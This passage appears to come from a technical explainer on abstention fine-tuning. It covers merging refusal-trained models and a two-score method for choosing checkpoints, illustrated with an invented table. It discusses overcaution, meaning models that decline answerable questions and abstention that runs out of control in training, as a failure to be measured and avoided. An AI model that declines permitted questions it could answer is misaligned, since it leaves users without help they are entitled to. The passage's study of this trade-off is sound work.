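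Merging can also go wrong when both models have learned to refuse. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merges two versions of Gemma-3-1B, one trained to grade how harmful medical requests are and the other to refuse attacks. It describes refusal as overwriting recognition. A similar imbalance in abstention training could make a model quick to say "I don't know" but worse at telling when it should.

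### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers can treat every saved checkpoint, and every value of a, as a candidate model. Many researchers choose among candidates by performance on the trained task alone, as in the MedCalc experiments and in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*. This is risky for abstention. In *DeclineCraft*, fine-tuning moved all three tested models along the existing trade-off between attempting answerable questions and declining unanswerable ones, without improving it. Selecting for correct abstention alone would therefore favour the most cautious model.

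A safer procedure uses two scores:

1. Save checkpoints often, especially early in training, since Che and colleagues saw abstention run out of control within ten steps.
2. Compute an abstention score on held-out questions: u × (share of unanswerable questions declined) + (1 − u) × (share of answerable questions answered correctly), where u is the expected share of unanswerable questions in use.
3. Compute a capability score from mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests, with the same prompts as for the starting model.
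4. Discard checkpoints whose capability score has fallen by more than a set limit, and choose the one with the best abstention score from the rest.
5. Test the chosen model on new questions, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

The following invented figures show how the choice works.

| Checkpoint | Unanswerable declined | Answerable correct | Capability score | Abstention score, u = 0.5 | Abstention score, u = 0.1 |
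|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 72% | 75 | 46.0 | 66.8 |
| 200 steps | 50% | 70% | 75 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| 600 steps | 75% | 66% | 74 | 70.5 | 66.9 |
| 1,000 steps | 85% | 58% | 68 | 71.5 | 60.7 |

If half of users' questions are unanswerable, the last checkpoint has the best abstention score, but it has lost seven points of general capability. If the loss can be at most two points, the best choice is the checkpoint at 600 steps. If only a tenth of the questions are unanswerable, the checkpoint at 200 steps is best, and the one at 600 steps is barely better than the model before fine-tuning.

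The allowed drop in benchmark scores has to be large enough for the tests to detect. For two models that score about 75% on GSM8K, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so with a two-point limit on that benchmark alone, checkpoints would often be accepted or rejected by chance. Averaging several benchmarks reduces this noise, but small gains elsewhere can offset a large drop in coding.
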